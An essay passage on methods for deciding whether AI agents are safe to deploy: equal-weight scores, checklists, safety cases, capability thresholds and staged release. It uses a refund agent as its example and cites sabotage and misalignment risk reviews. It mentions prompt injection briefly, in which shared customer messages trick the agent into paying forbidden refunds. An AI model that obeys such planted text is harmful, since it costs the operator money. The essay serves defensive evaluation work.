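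According to Dawes, experts are good at choosing what to look at and rating it, but bad at combining the ratings in their heads. In one study, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity. A formula that used the doctors' ratings of the separate features predicted how long the patients lived, but their overall ratings did not.

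Consistency is probably part of the explanation. When researchers fit a formula to imitate one judge's past decisions, the formula usually predicts better than the judge, because it applies the judge's own policy without day-to-day variation. In one study, such formulas beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they imitated. A retailer with no failure records could fit a formula to its reviewers' past decisions, although the formula would also copy any mistaken beliefs the reviewers share.

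The evidence is limited. The judges in two of the four comparisons were graduate students, and the 0.19 correlation for the Oregon admissions committee came from only 23 of the 111 students. The correlations are also low. If scores and later ratings follow bell curves, a student in the lower half by the equal-weight score would also be in the lower half by the professors' ratings about 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the committee. The equal-weight score is more accurate than the committee, but still far from accurate enough to decide whether an agent should be deployed.

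Critics objected at the time that a correlation ignores how serious each kind of error is. Dawes replied that most social decisions mean picking the best from a set, such as the best applicants for a fixed number of places, so people need a good ranking. That reply works for university admissions but not for deciding whether to deploy an agent. If all ten of a retailer's agents are unsafe, it should release none of them, but a ranking can't show that they are all unsafe.

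### Whether agents meet the conditions

Equal weights work only if people know whether a higher score on each predictor means a better or worse outcome. Higher security ratings very likely mean fewer forbidden refunds. The effect of task success is less certain, because an agent that completes more requests may also complete more fraudulent ones. Documentation may have nothing to do with failures, and under equal weights a useless criterion counts as much as a good one. Suppose security has a correlation of 0.4 with safe behaviour. Adding four criteria that are unrelated to safety, and to one another, would cut the correlation of the total to 0.4 / √5, or 0.18. Dawes quotes an earlier paper's advice that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at", and nobody has yet established which variables those are for agents.

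For a rough score to beat expert judgement, conditions also have to stay fairly stable. Recht warns that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy and take great effort to keep up to date. Agents are a hard case because the models behind them change fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But change makes expert judgement less reliable too, because experts learned what to look for from older agents. Recht points out that when new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither statistical rules nor experts can predict them.

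Finally, somebody has to record outcomes, and companies have few records of agents' failures. Without them, nobody can show that either a score or an expert predicts failure. Dawes recommends adding up the predictors even when the outcome can't be measured, as long as people know which qualities matter and whether each helps or hurts. This is the best defence of an untested readiness score, but it holds only if reviewers are right about those qualities.

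A retailer can start its own comparison of scores and expert judgement with little extra work. Before seeing an agent's total score, each reviewer writes down the chance that the agent will fail seriously. After a few years, the retailer can check whether the reviewers' estimates or the scores better predicted which agents would fail seriously.

### The broken leg

Experts often object that they notice decisive facts that no formula includes. Meehl's own example was Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90%. Likewise, a retailer should hold back its refund agent, whatever the agent's score, if a tester learns on the morning of the release that customers are sharing a message that makes the agent pay.

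Meehl accepted that experts can spot such facts, but wanted somebody to count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose agents that score 65 to 74 normally fail 15% of the time, and reviewers release 40 of them anyway because they think these are different. The formula predicts six failures. If only two fail, the reviewers probably do know something, since luck alone would produce two or fewer failures only about 5% of the time. If eight fail, the retailer should stop allowing such exceptions. The retailer can't use this method to check whether reviewers were right to block a high-scoring agent, because that agent never goes into service.

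A useful rule is to let reviewers overrule the score only by naming a specific fact that someone else can check, such as "the agent can now change delivery addresses." An opinion like "this team is very careful" would not be enough. If the same fact keeps coming up, the retailer can add it to the checklist.

Broken-leg cases may be more common among agents than among parolees, because a single permission can determine how much harm an agent can do. Recht also argues that the comparison favours the formula because it uses only questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. The comparison gives experts no credit for discovering what to measure. For example, somebody had to think of planting text in a customer's message before anyone could rate the refund agent's resistance to it. Recht warns that too many mechanical rules can erode expertise and make people complacent, and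 reviewers who only fill in ratings may not think of the next attack.

### A checklist as a reminder

A checklist can prevent failures even if it doesn't predict them. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, for example, has 19 items meant to improve communication in the operating team and make care more consistent. Teams don't add up the ticked items to estimate a patient's risk of death. If the checklist works, it does so by helping the team notice and correct something it forgot.

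Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied what happened when hospitals across the province adopted such checklists. The table's figures for the first study come from Psych Safety's summary, and those for Ontario come from NEJM Journal Watch and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

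| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | More than 100,000 procedures in each period |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, no significant change after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The Ontario study covered so many operations that chance could not have hidden a fall in deaths of almost half, like the one in the eight hospitals, though it could have hidden a fall of about a tenth.

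One explanation is that many Ontario surgeons ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals there reported their own compliance, and Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the perfect figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a 12-part training programme in South Carolina. Its organisers also reported uneven results from large-scale adoption of the checklist, and concluded that surgical teams have to change their behaviour for it to work.

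The checklist may also not have been what saved lives in the eight hospitals. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, so a change in the teams' culture during the project could have produced some of the improvement. Ontario may also have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study from a Chilean hospital where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, suggests that the list may help most where standards are not yet high. The two studies can't show which explanation is right, and the wider evidence is mixed too, as the title of a review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, indicates.

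For an agent checklist, the most likely danger is the one Leape raised. A retailer can look for it by counting the faults that teams find and fix because of the list. If 50 agents in a row get a tick for "someone has restored a backup" and no team had to stop and do it, either every team had already done it or teams are ticking the box without checking. Using a checklist to find faults requires no weights or pass mark. A pass mark may even make the list less effective, since a team that needs the points has a reason not to admit that it forgot something.

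### Safety cases

Several other methods avoid a total score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the retailer claims that forged complaints will cost it no more than $5,000 a month. It argues first that the payment software gives each customer at most one $50 refund a month without a clerk's approval, and second that no more than 100 customers a month will trick the agent. Tests of the payment software can establish the first part, which will still hold if the retailer changes the agent's model. The second part is a guess about how many people will try, and readers can see how much the $5,000 claim depends on it.

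In a safety case, good documentation can't make up for weak security, because it has no bearing on the claim. But reviewers can still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, which is the kind of overall judgement the doctors made badly in the Hodgkin's study. The developers also usually write the argument, and they will choose the evidence that helps them.

Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and that the same conclusion would hold for later models within a stated scope. Defining the scope is a sensible way to handle updates, because developers then know when they need a new argument. Anthropic's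 February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reviewer can make this kind of objection only if someone has written down how the evidence leads to the conclusion.

### Capability thresholds and two readings of 1.97

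Frontier laboratories also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in one dangerous area that trigger extra precautions. A threshold works like a hard block because good results in other areas can't offset crossing it. People still have to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than, say, more computing power.

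In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR saw the private version and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

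METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two assessors therefore disagreed about the threshold even though their numbers were much the same.

Better measurement might not have settled the matter. METR's separate estimate of the acceleration was also about two, with a range from about 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That range is too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had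 found most informative, so outsiders can't check these interpretations. Fixed tests would leave less room for interpretation, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the results to be informative.

The wording "observe or expect" makes the threshold more cautious, but assessors with different expectations can also disagree about when a company reaches it. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published evidence and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

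Reviewers can also get different evidence. METR had extensive internal data for its November review, but for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report. An organisation that compares outside reviews should therefore check what each reviewer saw before treating their conclusions as equally well founded.

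### Staged release

A staged release lets the retailer observe much of what it would otherwise have to predict. The retailer might give the refund agent 1% of its 50,000 monthly requests, then 10%, then all of them, and return to the old system if something goes wrong. During the first month, auditors check all 500 cases, and the retailer withdraws the agent if they find three or more forbidden refunds. Under this rule, the retailer would withdraw an agent with a 1% rate of forbidden refunds about 88% of the time, but would withdraw one with a 0.1% rate only about 1% of the time. With a $50 limit on each refund, even an agent that paid every request in the first month would cost at most $25,000.

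The method needs no theory about which criteria predict failure, and the retailer can repeat it after each change of model. It offers little protection against irreversible harm, such as a leak of customers' data. It can also miss rare faults, and fraudsters may not bother to target an agent that handles only one request in a hundred.

People disagree again when auditors have to decide what counts as a forbidden refund, or when managers want to explain away the third one. Writing the definition and the stopping rule beforehand reduces both problems. The monitoring can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The retailer should therefore plant a few forbidden refunds in the audit sample to check that the auditors catch them.

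### Combining scores with judgement

The retailer can have people rate the criteria and use arithmetic to combine their ratings. Each reviewer would examine the evidence and rate every criterion alone, in writing, before any meeting. Averaging removes more error when the reviewers haven't influenced one another. The meeting can then concentrate on criteria where the ratings are far apart. If one reviewer gave security 30 and another gave it 80, the first may have found a problem serious enough to override the overall score. Reviewers should change a rating only when they can name the evidence that changed their mind, so that the loudest person doesn't decide the result.

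The ratings and the weights can also come from different people. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s, in which politicians and campaigners argued over which bullets the police should use, though few of them understood the bullets. Researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones, and found a bullet that stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one in use. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on the main aims, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Most of the benefit therefore came from separating the ratings from the weights. The retailer could do the same by having testers rate the agents and managers decide how much a forbidden refund matters compared with a slow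 reply.

A few hard blocks can cover faults that nobody would accept, as long as reviewers can check them consistently. For example, the retailer might block deployment if the refund agent makes any forbidden payment during a fixed set of attacks. The total score then doesn't have to catch these faults, so the retailer can use it for less demanding decisions, such as which agents to test further.

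Suppose the retailer has 40 agents, four of which would fail seriously, and can run a thorough attack test on only ten. If it picked ten at random, it would test one of the four on average. If it picked the ten with the lowest scores, and the score had an AUC of only 0.7, it would test about two of them. Choosing which agents to test is the kind of comparative choice for which Dawes's evidence is strongest, and a mistake leads to an unnecessary test instead of a blocked agent. The retailer should still use a couple of the ten tests on agents picked at random from the rest. If those agents have serious faults as often as the low scorers, the score isn't helping. The random picks also mean that a team that has padded its ratings can't count on avoiding the test.
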